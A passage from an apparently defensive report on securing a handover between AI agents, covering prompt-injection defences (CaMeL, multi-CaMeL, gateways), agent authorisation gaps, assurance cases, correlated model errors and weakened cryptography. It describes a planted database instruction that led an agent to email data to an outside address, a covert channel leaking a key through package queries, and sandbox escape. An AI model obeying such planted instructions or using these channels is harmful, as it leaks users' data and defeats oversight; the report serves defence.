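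*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) raised the separate problem that Python's flexibility makes plans hard to check before they run, and it recommended a stricter language. LLMbda still does its checking during the run.

#### When one agent instructs another

A successor with subagents needs a further safeguard. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent treated the database entry as data, but then pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the data to the outside address.

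Their fix, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks rarely or never worked on the strongest models even without a defence, so the benchmark is weak evidence of how those models would fare against a determined attacker.

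On a second benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

### Budgets and forbidden combinations

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, starts from the assumption that an attacker already controls the model. A gateway outside the model lets an action through only if it passes six checks:

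1. The request comes from an identified agent in the chain of delegation.
2. The action is within that agent's permissions and remaining budget, and doesn't complete a forbidden combination with earlier actions.
3. The request belongs to this task and these details, so nobody can replay an old one.
4. If the action could do serious harm, it has a single-use approval.
5. The gateway can record the action in a protected log.
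6. The action fits the purpose that the user declared at the start.

Each agent has a scope (R, A, D, X), made up of the resources, actions and kinds of data it may use, and the combinations of actions it may not. On delegation, the gateway combines the parent's scope with the one for the subagent's role:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The subagent may do only what both scopes allow, and it is bound by every prohibition in either one. It also inherits the record of how much of the budget its parents have used, which is necessary in the $500 example.

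Muruaga tested the gateway by inserting the attacker's tool call into AgentDojo runs, right after the first legitimate call, so that the results didn't depend on whether a model could be tricked into making it. The gateway stopped every attack that sends data or money out, while 75 to 100% of these succeeded without it. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that create or alter things such as calendar entries and scheduled payments. The gateway also lowered the agent's completion rate on legitimate tasks, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

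Common agent software provides little of this. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, compared three frameworks for building agents, and the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), with eight requirements:

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Trace every permission back to a person | No | Partly |
| Narrow permissions at each delegation | No | No |
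| Tie each credential to one program, so that a thief can't use it elsewhere | No | Partly |
| Issue short-lived credentials | No | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | No | Partly |
| Withdraw permissions promptly | No | Partly |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | No | No |
| Enforce permissions outside the model | No | Partly |

These are default settings, and none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorisation system. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the model, and judged the rest from code or specifications. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose, but they cite an independent audit that reached the same conclusion about LangGraph. Their entries for MCP on keys, withdrawal and logs are doubtful because another table in the same paper rates all three differently.

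They also built a broker, about 160 lines of code, that issues a narrower, short-lived token at each delegation and checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked subagent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared one credential. This result mostly confirms that the broker follows its design. The tests used no live model, so they don't show how much useful work a subagent could still do under such tight limits. As they expected, the broker did not stop an attacker who had stolen a token and could pass as the program it belonged to.

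### Where limits on authority fall short

Permissions are hard to set for open-ended work because nobody can list in advance everything that, say, six months of maintenance will require. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures on legitimate tasks came from committing to a plan before seeing the data, since the need for some steps becomes apparent only partway through. The delegator can reduce this problem by mainly restricting actions that are hard to undo. One session of the successor can then search and draft freely without any credentials, and a fresh session with narrow permissions can carry out the result. Requests for extra authority should go to a person, but they have to be rare, or the person will start approving them automatically.

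*Harmful combinations.* The successor may need to read unreleased code and to email customers, and together these permissions are enough to leak the code. Muruaga's forbidden combinations address this, but only for combinations on the list. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair of actions was missing. The list also has to include sequences longer than pairs, because an agent could copy the code into a harmless-looking file that another agent later sends. Splitting the steps between two sessions still defeats the gateway, because it starts each session with an empty record. CaMeL tracks the data itself, so it needs no list of combinations, but its labels would also have to persist from one session to the next.

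Access control can't stop a resource from giving wrong answers. The plugin's tool server can do serious damage by recommending a vulnerable package, and it needs only permission to answer. Honest mistakes can cause harm in the same way. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw subagents return data for similar machines or dates when they couldn't find the data requested, and the parent agent continued with its plan. The successor has to check the answer, and where it can't, the delegator can only reduce the consequences, for instance by sending each release to a few test customers first.

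*Attacks on the isolation itself.* The sandbox around a program is also software, and AI models have become good at finding flaws in software. Selsam's models got false proofs past Lean's kernel, and most sandboxes are larger than that kernel. A protected virtual machine doesn't solve the problem, because it protects its contents from the host but doesn't confine the program. It helps to keep the code that enforces the isolation very small, as in Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, or to prove it correct, as Garby and colleagues did. It's safer still to keep valuable secrets on another machine, so that a script that breaks out of its sandbox doesn't find them there.

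Even a flawless sandbox can leak data through the connections it allows. Suppose the plugin's script may query the tool server about any of 1,024 packages. Its choice of package can encode 10 bits per query, so 26 queries are enough to leak a 256-bit key. The company can close this channel by having its own program query the same full list every morning instead. Finding all such channels is much harder, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the classical methods for it may not be enough against agents that act strategically.

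### The authority of the five resources

In the invented handover, the successor runs on the rented GPU server, so anyone who controls the server can use every permission the successor holds. The successor's credential for publishing releases should therefore be a macaroon that expires daily. It should work only for this library, and only for a version that the approval service on the company's own hardware has just approved. The successor's write access to the repository should exclude the theorem statements and the signed lists of hashes.

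| Resource | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Read proofs, theorem statements and the library of earlier proofs; return a verdict | Use the network, hold credentials, change the files it reads |
| Plugin | Its script may work on a disposable copy of the repository, with packages from a store of reviewed versions. Its tool server may receive a fixed list of package names and return version numbers | Reach the original repository, any credential or the open internet |
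| Rented GPU server | Hold the code and keys that its work requires, along with the successor's short-lived permissions; connect to the company's machines | Hold signing keys, the root keys of macaroons, or code that the company can't risk leaking |
| Third-party model | Receive prompts and return text; read documents in order to compute the search index | Call tools, use the network, hold credentials |
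| Document store | Return passages, labelled with their source | Change the successor's signed instructions, or supply an email address or package version that goes into use unchecked |

The plugin takes the most work to limit. Its script would normally run with the user's privileges, so it needs a separate account with almost none. The plugin's written instructions have no privileges of their own, but they influence the successor and so gain the use of its privileges, as the customer gained the use of the compiler's. Only limits on the successor itself can restrict what those instructions cause.

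Before the handover, the delegator should test the restrictions by running a script in the plugin's place that tries to read the release credential, contact an outside address and change the original repository. The delegator should also try to publish an unapproved version. If any attempt succeeds, the delegator should fix the setup and repeat all the tests.

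## Combine the evidence and carry out the handover

The delegator now has a signed list of hashes, verdicts from several kernels, test results for the third-party model, attestation reports and a tested set of restrictions. Someone still has to use this evidence to argue that the successor can start work. Engineers call such a written argument an *assurance case*, and it links a top claim, through sub-claims, to evidence and stated assumptions. British law has required one for every North Sea oil platform since the early 1990s, after the fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

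### Building the case

1. State the top claim, including the property, the period and the kinds of failure it covers.
2. Split it into sub-claims, and write down why they are enough to establish it.
3. Continue until some piece of evidence directly supports each remaining claim. If there is no evidence for a claim, list it as an assumption.
4. Have someone else look for *defeaters*, reasons why a claim could be false even though its evidence is genuine. Fix each one or add it to the assumptions.

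The kernels accept the theorem behind the claim "the routing algorithm in version 3.2 returns the cheapest route", but the theorem establishes the claim only if its formal statement correctly expresses "cheapest route" and the compiled code does what the theorem describes. The tests of the statement support the first condition, but no evidence supports the second, so it becomes an assumption. A delegator that skipped the written reason in step 2 could easily have treated the kernels' acceptance of the theorem as sufficient.

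A case can also be worthless. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had left many hazards unresolved. The delegator has a similar bias because it chose the five resources and is trying to finish. Step 4 should therefore go to another agent or a person who gains nothing from approval.

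### The case for the invented handover

The evidence can support a top claim that, for six months, no accidental or deliberate fault in any one of the five resources will lead to an unapproved release or to a release that lists an unproved theorem as proved. The claim leaves out a lot, including the secrecy of unreleased code.

The argument is that a bad release needs either a way around the approval service or a way to mislead it. The service runs on the company's own hardware, and it accepts a theorem only if a kernel running away from the rented GPU server also accepts the proof. Each resource then contributes one claim:

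| Resource | Justified claim | Main evidence | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every theorem that a release lists as proved follows from the permitted axioms | Several kernels accept the proof, one of them away from the rented server | The kernels share no fault that the proof exploits |
| Plugin | Its script can't reach the release credential or the original repository | A hostile test script failed to reach either | Nobody can break out of the sandbox |
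| Rented GPU server | At its last start, it loaded the measured software on the recorded chips | An attestation report that the company's own verifier checked | Nobody with physical access has attacked it |
| Third-party model | Nothing it writes gets into a release without a kernel's acceptance or a code review | The approval service's settings and log | Reviewers would notice a security hole hidden in its code |
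| Document store | No document can change the successor's signed instructions | The hash check at the start of each session | The successor treats labelled text as information and doesn't obey it |

One defeater for the plugin's claim is that the sandbox runs on the rented server, so anyone who controls the server can open it. The top claim still holds because the approval service and the outside kernel run elsewhere. But the top claim now relies on those two parts more than on anything else, and they were not among the five resources, so they need rows of their own.

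### A ladder of assurance

The evidence in the table varies a lot in kind. The following ladder is this report's own way of grading it, not an established standard:

| Rung | What the successor has | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reputation only | Other users are satisfied | The cloud company's record of keeping machines running | An attack on this customer alone |
| 2. Tested | A sample of good results | The model's 3,000 tasks without a serious failure | Inputs unlike the sample, or ones an attacker chose |
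| 3. Origin shown | A signed record that ties the files to a source | The plugin's reviewed files | A careless review or a dishonest supplier |
| 4. Running state shown | A hardware report on the software that started | The server's measured image | A physical attack, or a break-in after the start |
| 5. Each result checked | A check of every answer before use | The lower bound on a delivery plan's cost | A wrong definition of a correct answer |
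| 6. Property proved | A proof for every input, from a small trusted base | The routing theorem | A wrong statement, or code that differs from the mathematics |

The best-known official scale is in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security. It has seven levels, from EAL1 ("functionally tested") to EAL7 ("formally verified design and tested"), and each includes the requirements of the levels below it. The ladder used here isn't cumulative. For example, the successor can check a solver's certificate without knowing who wrote the solver, so the solver's answer can reach rung 5 without any evidence on rung 3.

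A Common Criteria level measures how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product against a stated set of requirements, not how secure the product is. Windows 2000 reached level EAL4 in 2002, under requirements that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. Microsoft kept patching serious vulnerabilities in it for years. A buyer who knew the level but not the assumption would have learned very little about how secure Windows 2000 was on a computer connected to the internet.

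A single rung for each resource would mislead in the same way. For the rented server, the correctness of its matrix products is on rung 5 if the successor checks each one, the secrecy of the code in its memory is on rung 4, and its availability is on rung 1. An average would describe none of these. Rating the server by its lowest rung would rule it out even for public proofs, which it can handle well, and rating it by its highest would suggest that it is safe for secrets. The record should therefore give a rung for each claim about a resource. A higher rung isn't always better, because a test of a property the successor needs is more useful than a proof of one it doesn't need.

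### How much could proof cover?

Some researchers want to prove far more than a routing theorem. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to controllable advanced AI. They reason that a clever enough adversary will find any gap that testing leaves, but no amount of intelligence can do what is mathematically impossible. They expected AI to do the hard work of finding proofs, which a simple checker could then verify.

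David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a fuller plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which certifies that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier's guarantee may be a bound on a probability. They grade each part on its own scale, so a strong verifier can't hide a poor world model.

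Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, which the world only approximately follows. For the dangers people worry about most, such as an engineered virus, nobody has a good enough model of the biology or could measure the starting conditions. Dickson also doubted that AI would fill these gaps in time. Someone would also have to keep inspecting the actual machine to confirm that it still matched the one in the proof.

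Tegmark and Omohundro have since proved largely right about the labour. AI wrote a Lean kernel and its consistency proof, and AI provers now handle production cryptographic code. Dickson's objection has also held up. The memory-bus attacks succeed against processors whose documentation excludes them, and some of OpenAI's Lean files prove something other than the paper's main theorem. Reducing the work of writing proofs doesn't help with either problem.

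The two sides disagree more about modelling the whole world than about modelling a delivery route. The library can prove that a timetable has no late deliveries if every journey takes at most its listed maximum, but it can't prove anything about traffic. The maximum times are a small world model that anyone can read, and the successor can compare them with customers' journey records. If a journey exceeds its maximum, the successor knows that the guarantee no longer applies. This seems the most useful lesson of the guaranteed-safety programme for a handover, and it doesn't require settling whether the programme can work for an entire AI system.

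### Adding up the probabilities

Suppose the successor needs all five resources, and each has a 99% chance of working as claimed. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five work is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%. The union bound from the beginning of the handover gives at least 95% however the failures are related, so assuming independence raises the figure by only about 0.1 percentage points.

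It matters a great deal for backups. If two checkers each accept a given false proof with a probability of 1%, and their errors are independent, the chance that both accept it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But if they make the same mistakes, it is still 1%, a hundred times higher. Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's failures have a cause that affects both:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.108%

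That is more than ten times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a third checker exposed to the same cause lowers it only to about 0.1%, so the delegator would do better to look for the shared cause, which might be a copied design, a common runtime or the same server.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence task, and each program ran on the same million test inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. The programmers hadn't copied from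 each other, but some parts of the problem were hard and different people got them wrong.

Language models have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same public text. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random wrong answers would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

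So if the successor asks a second model to review the third-party model's code, it shouldn't multiply their error rates. It can instead measure how much their errors overlap by planting known flaws and counting how many both models miss. The result holds only for flaws like the planted ones. A compiler, a test suite or a kernel is a better second check on a language model's work than another language model, because it works by a different method.

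Very small probabilities need special suspicion. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when a calculated risk is tiny, the chance of a mistake in the calculation can outweigh the result. By Solberg's analysis, a false Sable proof passes with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰³. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious bug in the checking program, and a 1 in 10 chance that an attacker finds and uses it, the risk from the bug is 1 in 10,000, which is so much larger that the 2⁻¹⁰³ no longer matters.

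Most of the figures in this calculation would be guesses, and so would the 99% for each resource. The only measured bound in the handover is the 3/n bound for the model. The arithmetic is still useful for finding where dependence would cause problems, but the delegator shouldn't put "95% safe" at the top of the record.

### Evidence that goes out of date

Some evidence, such as a certificate or a macaroon, has an expiry date. An attestation report has none, but it describes only one start of the machine, so it stops being useful after a restart. The model's test results become weaker evidence gradually as the work changes. A kernel's result can lose its value suddenly if somebody finds a bug.

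The assurance case makes such events manageable because the successor can follow its links backwards instead of rechecking everything or guessing what was affected. Suppose a kernel turns out to mishandle nested types, as Lean's did in July. The successor looks up the theorems that relied on that version, rechecks them with repaired kernels, and marks the releases that contain them.

*Revocation* withdraws evidence before it expires. The issuer publishes a list of withdrawn certificates or keys, and the recipient checks it before each use. If the recipient can't reach the list, it has to decide whether to accept the certificate. An attacker who controls the network can block the list, so the approval service should refuse. Refusing would cause more trouble than it prevents when the recipient is only reading an old design note. Revocation is less necessary for certificates with very short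 lifetimes, such as Sigstore's, which last ten minutes.

One such certificate turned out to last for ever. In Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on December 3, the security company describes a flaw in how Sigstore handled Ed25519, a common signature scheme. An Ed25519 signature consists of a point R on an elliptic curve and a number s. The recipient accepts it if

s·B = R + h·A

where B is a fixed point, A is the signer's public key and h is a hash that depends on the message. Sigstore accepted the curve's zero point as a public key. With A equal to zero, h·A is zero for every message, so one fixed signature is valid for any file at all.

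A thief with one stolen login token could get a certificate for this useless key and a timestamp for the fixed signature within the ten minutes. Because the timestamp covers the signature, which never changes, it would make a malicious file look properly signed even years later. Chainguard reported the flaw on November 22, and Sigstore's maintainers repaired the Go, Rust and Python software the same day. The flaw arose only when the signature scheme and the timestamps were used together. The successor needs the repaired verification software, and it can't assume that evidence becomes unusable when its stated lifetime ends.

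### When the mathematics behind a key weakens

Every signature in the handover relies on some mathematical problem being too hard to solve, and in 2026 AI began to test those problems quickly. In July, Claude Mythos Preview recovered keys that could sign for two HAWK-256 test keys after a few hours on one server, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). HAWK was a candidate standard at NIST, the US standards agency, and no deployed system used it.

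On November 30, Anthropic published AI-found results on *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM, which sets up secret keys, and ML-DSA, which makes signatures, rely on hard lattice problems. Both are NIST standards for *post-quantum* cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The main result is a quantum attack on certain structured lattices in which the number of steps grows like n^(log n), where n measures the size of the structure. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 raises n^(log n) from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹, whereas exponential growth of 2ⁿ would go from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸.

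CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains why the attack doesn't break the standards. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain security by using more components, so the attack's improved growth rate doesn't help it much. Even against their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. CIRG expects the attack to improve but recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards and wants organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the transition.

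The more urgent news is about older cryptography. On December 2, the US National Security Agency announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use, and it advised operators of national security systems to speed up their transition immediately. NSA (2026) gives no details of the discoveries. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that elliptic curves with 256-bit numbers, including P-256 and the curve behind Ed25519, are likely broken or much weaker than people thought. The accompanying technical advice flags these curves but still allows P-384, a larger curve, and RSA, an older scheme based on factoring.

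Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because earlier guidance had already named P-384 and RSA with at least 3,072 bits. But Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that the advice allows RSA with 2,048 bits in old systems, although it is weaker than P-256 by standard estimates. On December 3, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from March 15, 2027 the browser would stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, reports that Schneier has heard from a reliable source that P-256 is broken, though this is second-hand. Valsorda's reading now looks the more likely one. Nobody outside has published the attack or the resources it needs, and US agencies said in a joint statement that they see no "immediate and widespread threat".

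A cryptographic algorithm is another shared dependency. Sigstore's usual signing tool creates P-256 keys by default, and Intel signs its TDX reports with P-256. An attacker who could forge P-256 signatures might use the same technique to fake both a build record and a hardware report. The dependency graph should have a node for each algorithm so that it shows this common-cause failure. AMD's reports use P-384 instead. Hashes and macaroons don't use elliptic curves, so the recorded hashes remain trustworthy as long as the signature on them does. A finished proof is valid without a signature, but the theorem statement still needs protection.

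The company can sign the list of hashes with two schemes based on different mathematics, such as RSA-3072 and ML-DSA, and require both signatures, so that a forger has to break both schemes. The company should also re-sign older evidence before the scheme used to sign it fails. After that, nobody could distinguish a genuine 2025 signature from a forgery backdated to 2025, unless an independent log had recorded the genuine one before the scheme failed.

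The NSA warns that attackers are already storing encrypted traffic to decrypt later, and re-signing a file can't make a stolen copy secret again. Connections that carry unreleased code should therefore be the first to switch to a key exchange that combines ML-KEM with an elliptic curve.

#### How fast can a key be replaced?

NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines *crypto agility* as the capabilities needed to replace and adapt algorithms while preserving security and ongoing operations. The web is very agile. According to Hurst's *Where else does P-256 live?* (2026), about a quarter of web certificates depend on an authority with a P-256 key, but more than 99% of those will expire before Chrome's deadline. Browser makers can set a date, renewal is mostly automatic, and every browser already accepts alternatives to P-256. US caller ID is harder to change because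 16 of its 19 root keys use P-256, with certificates that run to 2035 or later, and phone companies must first add support for another type of signature to their systems.

The handover should allow a weak algorithm to be replaced, as the web does. The company needs someone with the authority to retire an algorithm, keys that expire within the project, and verification software that already accepts the replacement. The rented server may not allow this, because its keys are in a TPM chip, and Garrett writes that most TPMs older than a couple of years support only P-256 and RSA-2048. Keeping a P-256 key in the chip could still be safer than keeping a stronger key on a disk, if breaking P-256 costs more than extracting a key from the chip. Garrett estimates that extraction costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. The delegator can't compare the two costs without a price for the new attack,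 so it should record the chip's algorithm as an assumption with an early review date.

### What the successor receives

The delegator hands over the five resources together with a signed package that contains:

- **Evidence.** The proofs themselves, the signed hashes, build records, attestation reports, test results and review notes, each with its date and the version it covers.
- **Policy.** The permitted axioms, acceptable signers and algorithms, reference values for the server, and the limits on each resource's authority.
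- **Assumptions.** One sentence each, with the claims that depend on it and a date for reviewing it.
- **Stop conditions.** The events that end reliance on a resource, and who may restore it.
- **The means to recheck.** The exact kernels, known false proofs, test tasks and scripts behind the evidence, and access to a machine other than the rented server. A log that says "passed" is much less useful than the command that produced it.

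The stop conditions need the most care. A rule that halts the whole project after every alarm won't last long, because people will switch it off. Each rule should therefore name the work that can continue:

| Event | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels disagree about a proof | Releases that list the theorem | Drafting and other proofs |
| A plugin or instruction file has the wrong hash | The session that would load it | A new session without that file |
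| The server's report fails verification | The release of keys to the server | Public proof checks elsewhere |
| An issuer or the company withdraws a signature scheme | Acceptance of evidence that relies on it alone | Use of evidence re-signed earlier |
| The work moves to a new kind of task | Release of the model's code for that task | Proof drafts, and tests on the new tasks |

The approval service and the key service should also enforce these rules whenever they can detect that one applies, because anyone who controls the server controls what the successor sees. The successor may stop work on its own judgement, but only someone at the company should be able to remove an assumption or relax a stop condition.

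This package overlaps with a broader proposal from Google DeepMind. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a series of decisions that transfer authority and responsibility as well as work. It classifies tasks by properties such as *verifiability* (how easily the outcome can be checked) and *reversibility* (how far it can be undone). Highly verifiable tasks can be delegated without trust, and irreversible ones need stricter control. In the invented handover, the successor can likewise draft proofs freely but needs approval for each release.

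Tomašev and colleagues mainly discuss how far to trust the agent that takes on the work, and how to match that trust to its abilities. They include an agent's tools in their list of task properties, as resource requirements, alongside cost and duration. A capable, well-motivated agent can still have a faulty proof checker, so the assurance case needs its separate argument about tools. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a danger that signed evidence could make worse. Agents may carry out any request that doesn't break an obvious rule, and in a long chain each one then passes a mistake to the next. A successor could likewise accept a claim because the delegator signed it, without asking whether the claim still makes sense. The policy should therefore let the successor reject any resource and require it to report evidence it can't reproduce.

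The delegator should rehearse the handover before the successor gets the release credential. It can plant a known false proof, change one character in the plugin's script, replay an old attestation report and supply a test document containing an order to publish. The successor and the company's services should catch all four. The successor then rebuilds the proofs, reruns a sample of the tests and writes down which claims it accepts.

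If the successor accepts the claims the release process needs, the company issues it a credential and cancels the delegator's. Keeping both credentials valid would double the ways to publish a bad release. The delegator has also spent three months reading the same document store, and may have taken in something harmful that nobody has found yet.
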